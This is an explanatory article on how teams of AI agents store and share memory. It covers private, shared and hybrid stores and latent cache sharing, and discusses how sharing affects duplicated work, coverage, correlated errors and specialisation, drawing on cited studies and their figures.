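# Duplicated Knowledge and Correlated Errors in the Shared Memory of Multi-Agent AI Systems

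## How groups of AI agents store and share what they know

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Software around the model gives it instructions and tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, carries out the actions it outputs, and feeds the results back for the next step. Many operators now run several agents on one job, with one planning, another searching, and others writing and reviewing code. A language model by itself retains nothing between calls, so developers add memory. Agents on a team often share this memory, so one can read what another wrote earlier.

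A model works from its context, the text it receives as input each time it produces an output. This includes the instructions, the task, earlier messages and results from tools. A context has a limited size and ends with the session. To keep information longer, agents save it as text in a store, a database outside the model from which they can later retrieve it. Each item in a store, called an entry, can be a fact, a summary of a long session, a lesson from a failed attempt or a procedure that worked.

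When people say that an agent "knows" something, they may mean that the information is in the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), in the agent's current context, or in a store that the agent can search. Every copy of a model has the same weights, while a context belongs to one agent at one moment, and an entry in a store has no effect until a search retrieves it. People use "memory" just as loosely. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview for people who build agents, applies the word to conversation history, a file of repository instructions, a searchable collection of documents, a checkpointed workflow, and a store that several agents use.

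Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey, put the loop into one line:

$$a_t = \pi_i(o_t^i, m_t^i, Q)$$

At time $t$, agent $i$ uses its policy $\pi_i$ to choose an action $a_t$ based on its observation $o_t^i$, the text it has retrieved from memory $m_t^i$, and the task $Q$. The memory system has three operations. Formation turns raw material such as tool outputs into candidate entries, evolution merges, corrects or discards entries, and retrieval selects the ones to place in an agent's context: $m_t^i = R(M_t, o_t^i, Q)$. The observation, the retrieved text and the policy carry the agent's index $i$, but the memory state $M_t$ does not. As written, agents may act differently on what they retrieve, but they all draw on the same memory, and their searches differ only because their observations do. However, Hu and colleagues leave the internal structure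 of $M_t$ open, so it could have private compartments.

### The life of one note

Tencent Cloud's *Multi-Agent Shared Memory and Project Collaboration*, a documentation page for the company's PostgreSQL database service, gives a code example. A researcher agent looks into a rival database, PolarDB, reports in one sentence that vector search runs at about 2,000 queries per second on datasets of around a million rows, and writes that sentence to the store. The entry holds the text, the agent that wrote it, the project, the time, a type (here, "finding"), a visibility level and free-form metadata. It also holds an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that a separate model computes from the text so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.

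Later, a planner agent needs data on how competing products perform. The same embedding model converts the planner's query, "Competing product performance data", into numbers. The database returns the project's five entries nearest to the query, each with its author and date. The software adds these entries to the planner's context, and the planner's language model generates its next output from everything in that context.

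The code creates the embedding from a short label ("Vector search performance of the competing product PolarDB"), not from the sentence containing the figure, so the search matches entries by subject. The planner would have received the entry whether the researcher had written 200 or 20,000 queries per second. The table has no column for the figure's source, though the researcher could choose to record it in the metadata.

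In the same example, the planner asks the researcher to compare two indexing methods on 10 million vectors, and the researcher reports that one of them, DiskANN, is 40% faster and needs 60% less memory. The planner then records a decision to adopt DiskANN as a new entry that other agents can retrieve. The entry gives the reason as "Better performance and lower memory usage," while the two percentages remain only in the task table. An agent that retrieves the decision therefore gets the conclusion without the measurements. Tencent Cloud also advises operators to have a large model summarise and compress old memories occasionally, which can move an entry even further from the original observation.

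### Private, shared and hybrid stores

A team's memory topology is the rule for which agents can read and write each store. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) borrows two basic types from computer hardware. In shared memory, all agents use one pool, while in distributed (private) memory, each agent has its own store and passes on only selected items. A shared pool makes reuse easy, but agents overwrite one another's entries or read stale versions of a fact. Private stores keep agents from interfering with one another, but what the agents know diverges over time.

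Coding assistants are a common example of agents with private memory. According to AAIF, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw keep durable context in files. The makers of mnemos, a shared-memory service for such agents, complain that these files often sit on a single machine, so one agent cannot use what another learned the day before. They have an interest in emphasizing this problem because they offer a solution, but the limitation they describe is straightforward. They don't mention that keeping files local also prevents a false entry from spreading to agents on other machines.

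*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a multi-agent system that imitates a software company. Five agents act as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester, and they publish documents in fixed formats to one global message pool instead of chatting. Any agent can fetch anything in the pool without asking another agent and waiting for a reply. Because irrelevant documents distract a model, each agent subscribes to the kinds its role needs. The architect, for example, subscribes to the product manager's requirements document but has little use for the tester's output. An agent starts work only after it has received every document it depends on.

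The subscription filters what enters each agent's context, but the agents still share one pool, so a mistake in the requirements document passes to the architect and then into the design that the engineer works from. The engineer also has its own record of earlier runs and bugs. It writes tests and runs its code against them, with up to three retries, a step that Hong and colleagues added because the first versions of their system had overlooked errors in review. When a run fails, the engineer compares its code with the requirements and the design from the pool, so it can find code that departs from these documents but is much less likely to find mistakes in the documents themselves.

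Some shared memory designs have no roles. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), another survey, describes one in which agents add pairs of prompts and answers to a common pool. When a new question comes in, a retriever picks out the relevant pairs, and agents use those earlier answers directly to produce the new one.

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines private and shared memory. After each subtask, a language model turns the conversation into short fragments, and a write policy assigns these to a private tier or a shared one. Each private tier belongs to a user rather than an agent, so several agents that serve the same person can draw on that person's fragments. For a new question, the system fetches the closest matches from the user's private tier and the closest from the shared tier, subject to permissions that depend on which agents and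 resources produced each fragment.

Rezazadeh and colleagues also measured how much shared memory reduces database queries. Five users asked six specialist agents questions about 609 news articles, with each agent having sole access to the articles on one subject. When half of the questions overlapped between users, agents with a fully shared memory queried the article databases up to 61% less than agents with isolated memories. Average accuracy stayed above 0.90 with sharing and was only slightly lower without it, so the benefit was almost entirely the reduction in queries. I would add, though they do not, that each avoided query also meant the answer relied on an earlier agent's interpretation of the articles, without any agent rechecking them.

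Sources disagree about which topology is most common. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current frameworks either share everything or give each agent a private store, and access lists for natural-language records remain unexplored. The claim about access lists is hard to reconcile with Collaborative Memory, which dates from May 2025. Yu and colleagues think most real systems fall between the two extremes, with local working memory and selected shared items. Both descriptions may be right, since developers can combine a framework's components in their own systems.

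### Sharing without a store

Agents can share a lot of information without a memory store. The simplest example is a file of repository instructions, which goes into the context of every agent that works on the code, along with any errors in it. A shared transcript has the same effect. In AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, agents build on each other's contributions through a shared context.

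*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline of planner, critic, refiner and solver, in which the software appends each agent's output to the next agent's input. The critic therefore assesses the plan with the planner's reasoning in its context.

LatentMAS removes the text passed between agents. A transformer, the kind of network behind the agents' language models, converts text layer by layer into vectors called hidden states. At each layer it also saves two sets of vectors, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute earlier positions for every new word. These saved vectors are the KV cache, which is in effect the model's working memory of its context.

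In LatentMAS, the first agent processes the question and its instructions in the normal way. The system then feeds the last layer's hidden state $h$ back in as the next input instead of picking a word. Hidden states differ from the inputs the first layer expects, so the system first multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W_a$ to get the input $e = hW_a$. It computes $W_a$ once from the model's input and output layers. The system repeats this loop for up to 80 steps, then copies the agent's KV cache from all layers and places it in front of the next agent's cache. The next agent continues from there, and only the last agent writes text.

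Zou and colleagues prove that the receiving agent's outputs are equivalent to those it would produce if given its predecessors' outputs directly. No information is lost in the transfer, so mistakes must be passed on intact too. On nine benchmarks, with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, they report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than single models and text-based teams, with 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens. On an easy science test, however, their method scored 98.8% with one of the models, against 99.1% for the team that exchanged text.

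An operator has no messages to read, and a filter that looks for doubtful claims in text can check only the final answer. Later work keeps this arrangement. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), all four agents are instances of one model, and each adds to a cache that already contains what the earlier agents passed on. *SkillMem* (2026) adds an external memory of skills to the LatentMAS pipeline.

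### Four layers, and who can change them

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) divides agent memory into internal (weights, hidden states, KV caches) and external (text records, vector indices, structured stores). For somebody who runs a team of agents, it is more useful to distinguish four layers at which the agents can share knowledge: model weights, instructions, the retrieval system and the store. Transcripts and caches only carry what is in one agent's context into the next agent's, so they don't count as a fifth layer.

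Collaborative Memory uses the same model, OpenAI's gpt-4o, for the coordinator, the specialists, the module that rewrites fragments and the module that assembles the final answer. The health specialist and the sports specialist differ in their instructions and in the articles they can search.

| Layer | What the agents have in common in Collaborative Memory | What an operator can change |
|---|---|---|
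| Model weights | gpt-4o in every role | The choice of model for each agent; further training where the supplier allows it |
| Instructions | System-wide prompts for rewriting fragments | All of the wording, separately for each agent |
| Retrieval system | One embedding model and one similarity measure | The embedding model, the number of entries, filters by role or source |
| Store | The shared tier of fragments | Who reads and writes, and which entries to keep, correct or delete |

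The weights are the hardest layer to change, and people overlook them most easily. An operator who finds an error from training in a rented hosted model can switch models, add a correction to the instructions or, if the supplier allows it, train the model further. Giving agents separate stores does not fix the error, because two agents with no entries in common can still give the same wrong answer if they use the same weights. The retrieval system is also easy to overlook. Two agents that send similar queries through the same embedding model will retrieve much the same few entries from a store of thousands, so a large and varied store does not by itself give agents varied contexts.

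### A product on the market

Development teams can already get shared memory for their AI agents. In August 2026 Tencent Cloud announced Team Memory, an extension of its open-source project TencentDB Agent Memory. According to Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026), the software turns a team's past work into four kinds of material. Conversations become chat memory, project documents become a wiki that agents can query, code becomes a graph of symbols and call paths, and a successful troubleshooting session or code review becomes a "Skill", a procedure for similar tasks. At the start of a session the user selects a team, an agent and a task, and the system assembles memory to match. An agent that fixes bugs gets the code graph and earlier troubleshooting experience, while one that analyses requirements gets the wiki and previous discussions.

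Tencent's Team Memory has a hybrid topology with four levels of visibility: the owner alone, the whole team, particular users, roles or agents, and one agent within a team (Kerner, 2026, *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*). New material starts out private, so somebody has to decide to share it, whereas in the PostgreSQL example each new record is visible to the whole project by default. Kerner found nothing in the documentation about how to correct or retire a fact that other agents have already read and reused.

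It is unclear how many teams use the product. The GitHub stars measure developers' interest in the whole project, which had been public since May. Open Source For You's *Tencent Cloud Open Sources TencentDB Agent Memory v2.0* dates the stable version 2.0.0 to 3 August, but Kerner still called Team Memory a beta four days later. Research on shared memory is also newer than research on memory for a single agent. *AIM* (2026), which proposes a memory framework for several agents and users, describes much of the earlier work as fundamentally for one agent and one user.

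Tencent Cloud also promises that the accumulated memory stays usable when a team changes its models or agent frameworks. An entry, along with any errors in it, can therefore remain in use after the team has replaced the model that wrote it.

One reason to run several agents is that each has seen something the others have not. Once they read from a common store, they may no longer know different things, and a second agent that loads the same wiki and lessons as the first may add little. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the choice of which candidate memories become shared and durable as a separate problem from who has permission to read them. That choice also determines how much the agents will differ.

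It is also unclear whether the agents' agreement is still evidence that a claim is true. Suppose a planner, a coder and a reviewer all report that PolarDB handles about 2,000 queries per second. If each ran its own benchmark, three matching figures are good evidence. If all three retrieved the researcher's sentence, the figures come from one measurement at most, but the answers look the same in both cases.

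## Duplicated knowledge: waste, backup and lost coverage

"Duplication" in a team of agents can refer to three separate problems. A store may hold several entries for the same fact, several agents may have the same fact in their contexts, and several agents may do the same work.

Suppose two researcher agents each benchmark PolarDB and save the result. The work has been done twice, and the store has two entries for one fact. Deleting one entry removes the duplicate but does not recover the computing time, and every agent that searches for PolarDB's speed still retrieves the same figure. If one agent had run the benchmark and three others had read its entry, neither the work nor the entry would be duplicated, but all four would have the same knowledge from a single measurement.

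Reducing duplicated work often increases duplicated knowledge. Agents with private stores repeat one another's work because they cannot see what the others have found. A shared store avoids some of this repetition by giving agents the same knowledge. Hu and colleagues write that early frameworks with isolated memories were often redundant, and that global stores reduced the redundancy but brought clutter and competing writes. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) points out that copying the full record of a team's work into every agent's context also makes the system process the same text many times.

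Removing duplicates from a store can leave agents with more knowledge in common. Suppose a store holds three copies of every fact and each agent reads the nine entries that best match its query. Each agent learns three facts. Once the operator removes the extra copies, each agent learns nine, and if they all search for the same thing, the number of facts they share also rises from three to nine. The change is worthwhile because every agent knows more, but it doesn't make the agents any more different from one another.

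### Coverage and overlap

Coverage is the number of distinct items that a team holds between its members. The overlap between two agents is the number of items that both hold, divided by the number that at least one of them holds. If $E_i$ is the set of items that agent $i$ holds, then for a team of $K$ agents:

$$\text{coverage} = \left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{K} E_i\right| \qquad \text{overlap}(i,j) = \frac{|E_i \cap E_j|}{|E_i \cup E_j|}$$

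For more than two agents, one can average the overlap across all pairs.

Suppose four agents each read ten entries from a store. If they all read the same ten, coverage is 10 and overlap is 1. If no two agents read the same entry, coverage is 40 and overlap is 0. Both cases take forty reads and about the same compute. If $k$ of each agent's ten entries are common to all four and the rest are unique to it, coverage is $40 - 3k$ and the overlap of each pair is $k/(20-k)$. With five common entries, the team covers 25 and each pair's overlap is one third.

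Higher coverage is not always better, because every agent may need the same entry, such as the current version of the requirements. If the four agents' sets are disjoint, three of them lack that entry. A team that divides its knowledge also needs a record of who knows what, which psychologists study as transactive memory.

Overlap and coverage can also rise together if agents read more. If each of the four agents read 20 entries, with five common to all and the other 15 read by that agent alone, coverage would be 65 and overlap one seventh. Both are higher than in the disjoint case, where each agent reads ten entries.

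*Ask on Demand* (2026) tested three agents working on the same task in separate copies of an environment. An agent that lacked information could ask its teammates a question, and a small trained model decided whether the question was worth asking. If so, the system picked the teammate with the most relevant records and generated an answer from them. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the products these agents viewed overlapped slightly more than those viewed by agents working alone, yet the team viewed more distinct products. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the agents that could ask questions had the lowest average overlap of all the methods tested, and their coverage was about the same as that of agents working alone. They also completed 62.8% of the AppWorld tasks, against 53.9% without communication. The study measured overlap and coverage by the products and app functions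 that agents accessed, which are only a rough guide to what they learned.

### Why one search gives agents the same entries

A team that uses one similarity search tends towards the case with coverage of 10, because agents on the same job write similar queries and retrieve much the same entries. Differences in wording tend to change only the last few results.

Enlarging the store does little to raise coverage. Even ten thousand new entries on other subjects won't change any agent's top ten results, and a new entry that closely matches the job will enter every agent's top ten at once, so the results still overlap. To raise coverage, an operator has to change what each agent asks for or how the search selects entries. Diversified retrieval, for example, accepts somewhat less similar entries to get more variety.

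### A varied pool and varied agents

A pool can contain material from many agents while every agent that reads it retrieves the same few entries. *INMS* (Gao and Zhang, 2024) provided early evidence that pooling gives agents useful material. The study used nine agents in three domains: three wrote different kinds of poems; three solved puzzles, riddles and puns; and three made study, travel and fitness plans. Each domain had a pool of prompt-answer pairs, and a language model scored each new pair before it could enter. When an agent received a new prompt, a search model added as many as three earlier pairs to the agent's context as examples.

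All nine agents did better with examples than without. Each agent was scored on how close its answers were in meaning to a reference text. With GPT-4o as the agents' model, the limerick agent's score rose from 0.52 with no examples to 0.93 with three, and the riddle agent's rose from 0.64 to 0.88, but the sonnet agent's rose only from 0.52 to 0.54. Examples from agents that ran on other models also helped.

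However, Gao and Zhang compared these agents with agents that had no examples, so the result does not show that a shared pool beats a private one. They did not separate the pairs an agent had written itself from those of its teammates, and the limerick agent may have learned mainly from old limericks. Merging the three pools into one increased diversity, but the agents did worse than with a pool for their own domain.

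Another test used pools in which 75% of the initial pairs were biased. Performance suffered at first, then recovered as better pairs came in. But the scoring model had scored half of the biased pairs near 0 and the other half near 50, well below the admission threshold of 81. The experiment therefore shows recovery from faults that the filter could already detect. It is much weaker evidence about recovery from plausible falsehoods that the scoring model would have let in.

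*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested teams on 11 optimisation tasks with automatic scoring. Models from different families found structurally different solutions when they worked apart. Once agents read each other's complete outputs, their proposals converged within one round, mainly because they stayed close to the first solution they saw. These agents read one another's work directly, but a shared store that returns complete solutions could have the same effect, making agents more alike even if their differences had first made the store richer.

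### What sharing saves

*Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of the savings. In the study, three teams of agents, each with a coordinator and several specialists, worked on the same task in parallel, and a language model then combined their answers. Without a common store, the teams repeated many of the same web searches and wrote much the same code.

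Fioresi and colleagues added a store that lasts for only one task. After each step, a model writes a summary of 15 to 20 words, and a small trained model decides whether to save the summary with the agent's full output. Coordinators see all the saved summaries and can load the full text of any entry, so they don't depend on a similarity search to choose entries, though all three still see the same list.

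The tests used AssistantBench, a set of 181 web tasks, and GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require several steps and tools. The results below are for agents using GPT-5.1.

| Arrangement | AssistantBench score | Time per task | GAIA score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 21.7% | 724 s | 37.5% | 815 s |
| Three teams, nothing shared | 24.0% | 1,389 s | 47.9% | 1,005 s |
| Three teams, every step shared | 23.0% | 784 s | 44.2% | 967 s |
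| Three teams, selected steps shared | 26.7% | 882 s | 49.1% | 781 s |

Selective sharing reduced the average time by 37% on AssistantBench and 22% on GAIA compared with three separate teams. (The paper gives larger reductions, 44.6% and 25.1%, but these do not match the times it reports.) The gain in accuracy is less certain. On GAIA, selective sharing added 1.2 percentage points, or about two tasks, whereas running three separate teams instead of one had already added 10.4 points. With Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, more of the improvement came from selective sharing: three separate teams raised the GAIA score from 22.5% to 24.8%, and selective sharing raised it to 30.4%.

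Adding more separate teams stopped helping fairly soon. In a further GAIA test, teams without shared memory scored 23.0% with two teams, 25.4% with five and 22.4% with ten. Sharing every step was faster than sharing nothing, but it lowered accuracy on both benchmarks. Fioresi and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant or misleading entries in the shared memory.

They also measured how often agents use other agents' entries, which Gao and Zhang had not. On AssistantBench, with selective sharing, 69% of the entries that coordinators loaded came from a different team. If three teams contribute equally and choose entries without regard to who wrote them, about two thirds of what they load will come from other teams. The teams therefore seem to have used one another's work about as readily as their own.

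A team that saves time does not necessarily save computation. *Ask on Demand* compared its question-asking method with an adapted version of Learning to Share that used an untrained model to select entries. With the larger of its two models on AppWorld, the question-asking team used 9% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than separate agents, and the team with the adapted shared store used even more. Writing summaries and reading entries takes computation, so a team uses less overall only if it avoids enough repeated work to offset this.

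Sharing can also preserve details that would otherwise get lost. *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (Ou, Vaduguru and Fried, 2025) describes a team of agents that plans trips. Four experts search a database for transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and a planner turns their suggestions into an itinerary. When the planner had only the conversation, 17.5% of the plans contained at least one invented item, such as a restaurant that was not in the database.

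Ou and colleagues then had the software copy every search result into a notebook for the planner. Errors from invented details fell by 18%, and the share of plans that met every requirement rose from 1.25% to 5% with GPT-4o. All the overall pass rates in the paper are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests there were 80 tasks. If so, the number of fully successful plans rose from one to four. The share of individual user requirements that the plans met is a better guide, and it rose from 12.9% to 39.8%.

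Each expert saw its own search results and the public conversation, but never read the notebook. The planner also had everyone's exact results, so the team's knowledge was in one place and the hotel expert did not have to read flight tables.

### How agents end up doing the same work

Developers who run agents in parallel report that repeated work is a practical problem. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among subagents, each with its own context. At first, the lead agent could give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task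 boundaries.

Clear boundaries help only if the work can be divided. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini described how he had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Before starting a task, an agent claimed it by writing a file to the shared code repository, and if two agents claimed the same task, the second had to pick another. This worked while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents was no more useful than having one.

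Carlini solved this with GCC, an existing compiler known to work. His test software compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler, so different agents ran into different bugs. For quick tests, he also gave each agent a different random sample of the test suite. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when something that used to work had broken, and the team still covered all the files. The agents also kept rewriting functions that already existed elsewhere in the code, and he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

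Agents that share a record of their work can still duplicate it. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined CORAL, a system whose agents choose their own experiments and share their findings through persistent memory. In a software task, two agents added the same feature to the same version of a program and got the same score. They overlapped again on the next feature, even though one had posted a note claiming it.

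Zhang and colleagues instead built a system in which an adviser agent reads a summary of all the results and assigns each worker a particular experiment. Workers see their own assignment and results but not one another's files. When Zhang and colleagues removed the assignments, workers repeatedly built the same feature. The adviser used less than 0.6% of the tokens. Many of the study's other results come from single runs, because one long run can cost thousands of dollars.

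Agents running on the same model also repeat one another without any contact, because the model tends to make the same choices each time. *TIDE* (2026) tested parallel agents that looked for hidden problems in workspaces and software repositories. The agents shared nothing and together found only a couple of distinct problems per case. Removing duplicate reports did not help, because it could not recover problems that no agent had found. Telling later agents to look for less obvious problems raised coverage in the workspace test, but coverage stayed below a single agent's, and results on the repositories got worse. *TIDE* concludes that such an instruction is no substitute for telling an agent what others have already found.

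*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes the same tendency in systems that explore many versions of a program. The model often writes nearly the same program again, and separate branches of the search each rediscover facts that apply to all of them. Private stores therefore do not guarantee high coverage. A shared list of what the team has already tried can increase coverage if agents use it to look elsewhere. *Argus* (2026) does this for web research by tracking which pieces of evidence are still missing and sending each searcher to find a different one. The effect of sharing on coverage depends heavily on whether agents treat an entry as something to build on or as a reason to try something else.

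### When duplication is worth paying for

One reason to keep a copy is that an agent may fail. If four agents each hold ten different entries in their contexts and one crashes, the team loses ten entries. A copy outside the agents is enough to prevent this, without every agent holding all forty, because a replacement can read the ten it needs. Carlini's agents began each session in a fresh container with no earlier context and relied on progress files that previous sessions had kept up to date. Anthropic saves checkpoints so that an agent can resume after an error without repeating the whole job.

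Copies can also save time, because an agent that already has the task description and main constraints in its context does not have to search for them at every step. Yu and colleagues compare this to a computer's cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data the processor is using. But copies go out of date. If the requirements change, somebody has to update every copy or stop agents from using the old ones. Yu and colleagues consider this consistency problem the most pressing one in multi-agent memory. Duplication makes more sense for information that every agent uses often and that rarely changes than for a figure that changes by the hour.

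Finally, an operator may want the same work done twice as a check. *MACC* (2026), a paper on organising scientific work by AI agents, criticises researchers for repeatedly testing the same hypotheses because they don't share results, but it also lists a lack of replication among the causes of unreliable conclusions. These complaints are compatible because planned repetition can expose a mistake, while accidental repetition wastes resources when nobody compares the results.

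The team also needs a way to tell which result is right. In the AppWorld test, at least one of three separate agents succeeded on 67.2% of tasks. The system chose the attempt whose agent reported the most confidence, and that attempt succeeded on only 53.9% of tasks. On 13.3% of tasks, then, the system had a successful attempt but chose a failed one.

Copies can be used to check each other only if they also come from separate work. If a second agent runs its own benchmark of PolarDB and gets 1,200 queries per second instead of the researcher's 2,000, the team knows that something is wrong. An agent that retrieves the researcher's entry can only repeat it. Even when agents work separately, they may make the same mistake if they run on the same model.

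## Specialisation and knowing who knows what

Operators often try to make agents differ by giving each one a role in its instructions, such as security expert or database engineer. If both agents run on the same model and search the same store, their roles don't give either one any facts that the other lacks. A role can still change what an agent does, because a model told to look for security holes will write more about them. But the database engineer would do the same if it were given those instructions.

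Specialisation means lasting differences in what agents know or are good at, matched to their tasks. Agents can have high coverage without being specialised. For example, four agents that each hold ten random entries may have no entries in common, but an operator has no reason to send a task to one rather than another. The health and sports agents in Collaborative Memory are closer to being specialised, because each has sole access to the articles on its subject.

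An operator can check whether a "security expert" agent and a "database engineer" agent are really specialised by swapping their labels. If the new security expert finds security holes as well as the old one did, the agents differed only in their instructions. If the old one is still better at finding them, it has something the label did not supply, such as a private record of past vulnerabilities.

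### Dividing knowledge and remembering who has it

A team can know more than any one member can hold if its members divide the knowledge and remember who has which part. Psychologists call this transactive memory. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge inside organisations, traces the idea to Daniel Wegner's 1987 work. *Knowing Who Knows What* (2023), which applies it to robots, describes its two components as the group's knowledge, including which member has each piece, and the communication through which members build up and use that knowledge. New information goes to the member who deals with its subject, who keeps it, and the others ask that member when they need it.

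An office where only the accountant knows the tax rules works as long as everyone knows to ask the accountant. Similarly, if four agents each hold ten different entries, each agent needs a three-line directory in addition to its own entries, with one line for each other agent, instead of copies of the other thirty entries. The directory has to stay accurate, but according to *Hivemind*, it tends to go out of date, and people quietly abandon the system.

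Software can update a directory automatically. In *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025), a manager model reads the agents' outputs after each round and fills in a form listing what each agent contributed (one agent "flagged three data inconsistencies", for example) and the points on which the agents are starting to agree. Such a directory records who said what in the last round, but it does not show whether the same agent will know more about data problems next week.

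*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) uses "transactive memory" to mean a shared repository. Agents store records of how they carried out tasks, and other agents search it for records that might help. This improved results and saved steps in two test environments. The design works without specialists because agents look up records rather than colleagues.

### The argument that sharing erodes specialisation

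The case against sharing has three premises:

1. Agents that share a store read the same entries.
2. What agents read shapes what they do.
3. What agents do shapes what they write.

If all three hold, agents that start out different write increasingly similar entries, read them, and become more similar still. *LatentMem* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this "memory homogenization" and claims that it weakens agents' adherence to their roles and amplifies correlated errors.

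A toy model shows how far this could go. Let $d_t$ be the difference between two agents' knowledge after $t$ rounds, on some suitable scale. In each round, sharing removes a fraction $s$ of the difference, and the agents' separate work adds an amount $u$:

$$d_{t+1} = (1-s)\,d_t + u$$

If the agents do no separate work and $s$ is 0.2, about 11% of the original difference is left after ten rounds. If they do some separate work, the difference settles at $u/s$, whatever it was at the start, so sharing doesn't have to make agents identical. Doubling the rate of sharing, $s$, halves the remaining difference, and doubling the amount of separate experience, $u$, as well restores it.

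Whether agents read the same entries depends largely on who writes the query. Some systems, such as LatentMem, share entries by design: LatentMem searches its store once for each user question and bases every agent's memory on the result. When agents write their own queries, those with different roles can get different results, since "login vulnerabilities" and "login page layout" will match different entries. Agents that do the same job are the most likely to read the same entries.

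There is good evidence that what agents read affects what they do. In the optimisation tests by Ann, Liu and Tan, agents' proposals converged within one round of reading each other's solutions. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a team of agents using another memory system, OAgents, followed a record of an earlier run so closely that they violated the new task's specifications. Shared entries can also crowd an agent's own entries out of its context, even if nobody deletes the agent's entries.

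Agents' actions shape what they write almost by definition, because in most designs the entries come from the agents' own runs. But those actions also depend on which tasks the agents receive. If an operator sends all the security work to one agent, that agent keeps producing security entries, which is the $u$ in the model.

Each premise is plausible, but this evidence comes from different systems and mostly from single tasks. Testing the whole loop would require following the same team through a long series of tasks, once with private memory stores and once with a shared one.

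### LLMA-Mem: private, shared and hybrid memory compared

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that test. Its system, LLMA-Mem, has three kinds of memory, including episodic and procedural memory. Episodic memory records what the agents did on each task, how it turned out and what lessons a model drew from it. Procedural memory holds general strategies. Every few tasks, the system groups episodes with similar lessons, and if a group contains at least two successes, a model writes a reusable procedure from them. The system records how often each procedure later succeeds and fails.

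One procedure from the coding tests advises a team to have Agent 1 create a first version of the program before anyone plans or discusses it. Agents had viewed this procedure 117 times, and it had 24 successes and 22 failures. When an agent searches its memory, the system looks for procedures first, and for episodes only if no procedure is relevant enough. It ranks items by the sum of their similarity to the query and their importance, which for a procedure is its success rate.

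The third kind is transactive memory, which contains a profile of each agent $k$:

$$\alpha_k = \langle a_{id},\ S_k,\ \Gamma_k,\ \mathcal{H}_k,\ \xi_k \rangle$$

Each agent's profile holds its identifier, its areas of specialisation $S_k$, its estimated proficiency at each type of task $\Gamma_k$, its history of working with others $\mathcal{H}_k$, and its overall success rate $\xi_k$. The system also records which combinations of agents suit which tasks, and it uses all this information to divide up work and assign roles.

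An agent's profile is only as informative as the scores used to build it. The benchmark in this study scores the team's final output. If that score is also used as the measure of each agent's success, agents that worked on the same tasks all have the same success rate, and the rate can't distinguish a good coder from a poor one. Wu and colleagues did not test the system without the profiles, so how much the profiles contribute is unknown.

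LLMA-Mem can keep all three kinds of memory private to each agent or put them all in one shared store. The hybrid version keeps episodes private but shares procedures and team statistics among all agents.

The tests used MultiAgentBench, a set of tasks for agent teams, with 100 tasks each in coding, research and database work. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the results. The comparison of topologies covers only the coding tasks and one model, Qwen3-32B. The last column below averages the team's running mean score over the series of tasks, so early tasks count more than late ones.

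| Memory | Task score | Communication score | Average over the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.24 | 44.23 | 48.01 |
| Private | 49.68 | 46.69 | 49.43 |
| Shared | 46.79 | 45.96 | 48.62 |
| Hybrid | 46.52 | 40.32 | 46.92 |

Private memory did best on all three measures, though its task score was less than half a point higher than with no memory. Shared memory lowered the task score by about two and a half points compared with no memory. Wu and colleagues attribute private memory's advantage to the agents' different roles, since lessons that help a debugging agent are a poor fit for a planning agent.

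The hybrid result fits this explanation poorly. A hybrid team shares less than a fully shared one, so it should have scored between the other two, but it came last on every measure. Wu and colleagues say that the common part still causes interference between roles, which could explain why it did worse than private memory but not why it did worse than shared memory. Chance may account for some of the ordering, since there is only one figure for each topology and the gaps are one to three points on most measures.

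The study also varied the number of agents, on 16 research tasks.

| Model | Task score, 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | Tokens, 7 agents against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.08 | 76.89 | 77.33 | 78.22 | 6.4 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.08 | 72.44 | 73.75 | 73.33 | 6.7 times |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 60.95 | 57.95 | 63.33 | 75.71 | 6.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.31 | 72.86 | 70.00 | 71.67 | 5.0 times |

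For three of the four models, seven agents produced work of about the same quality as one but used five to seven times as many tokens. Average scores over the series rose more, but for these three models the gain came mainly from higher communication scores, which make little sense for a team of one. Wu and colleagues did not compare topologies at each team size, so it is unclear whether private memory matters more in larger teams.

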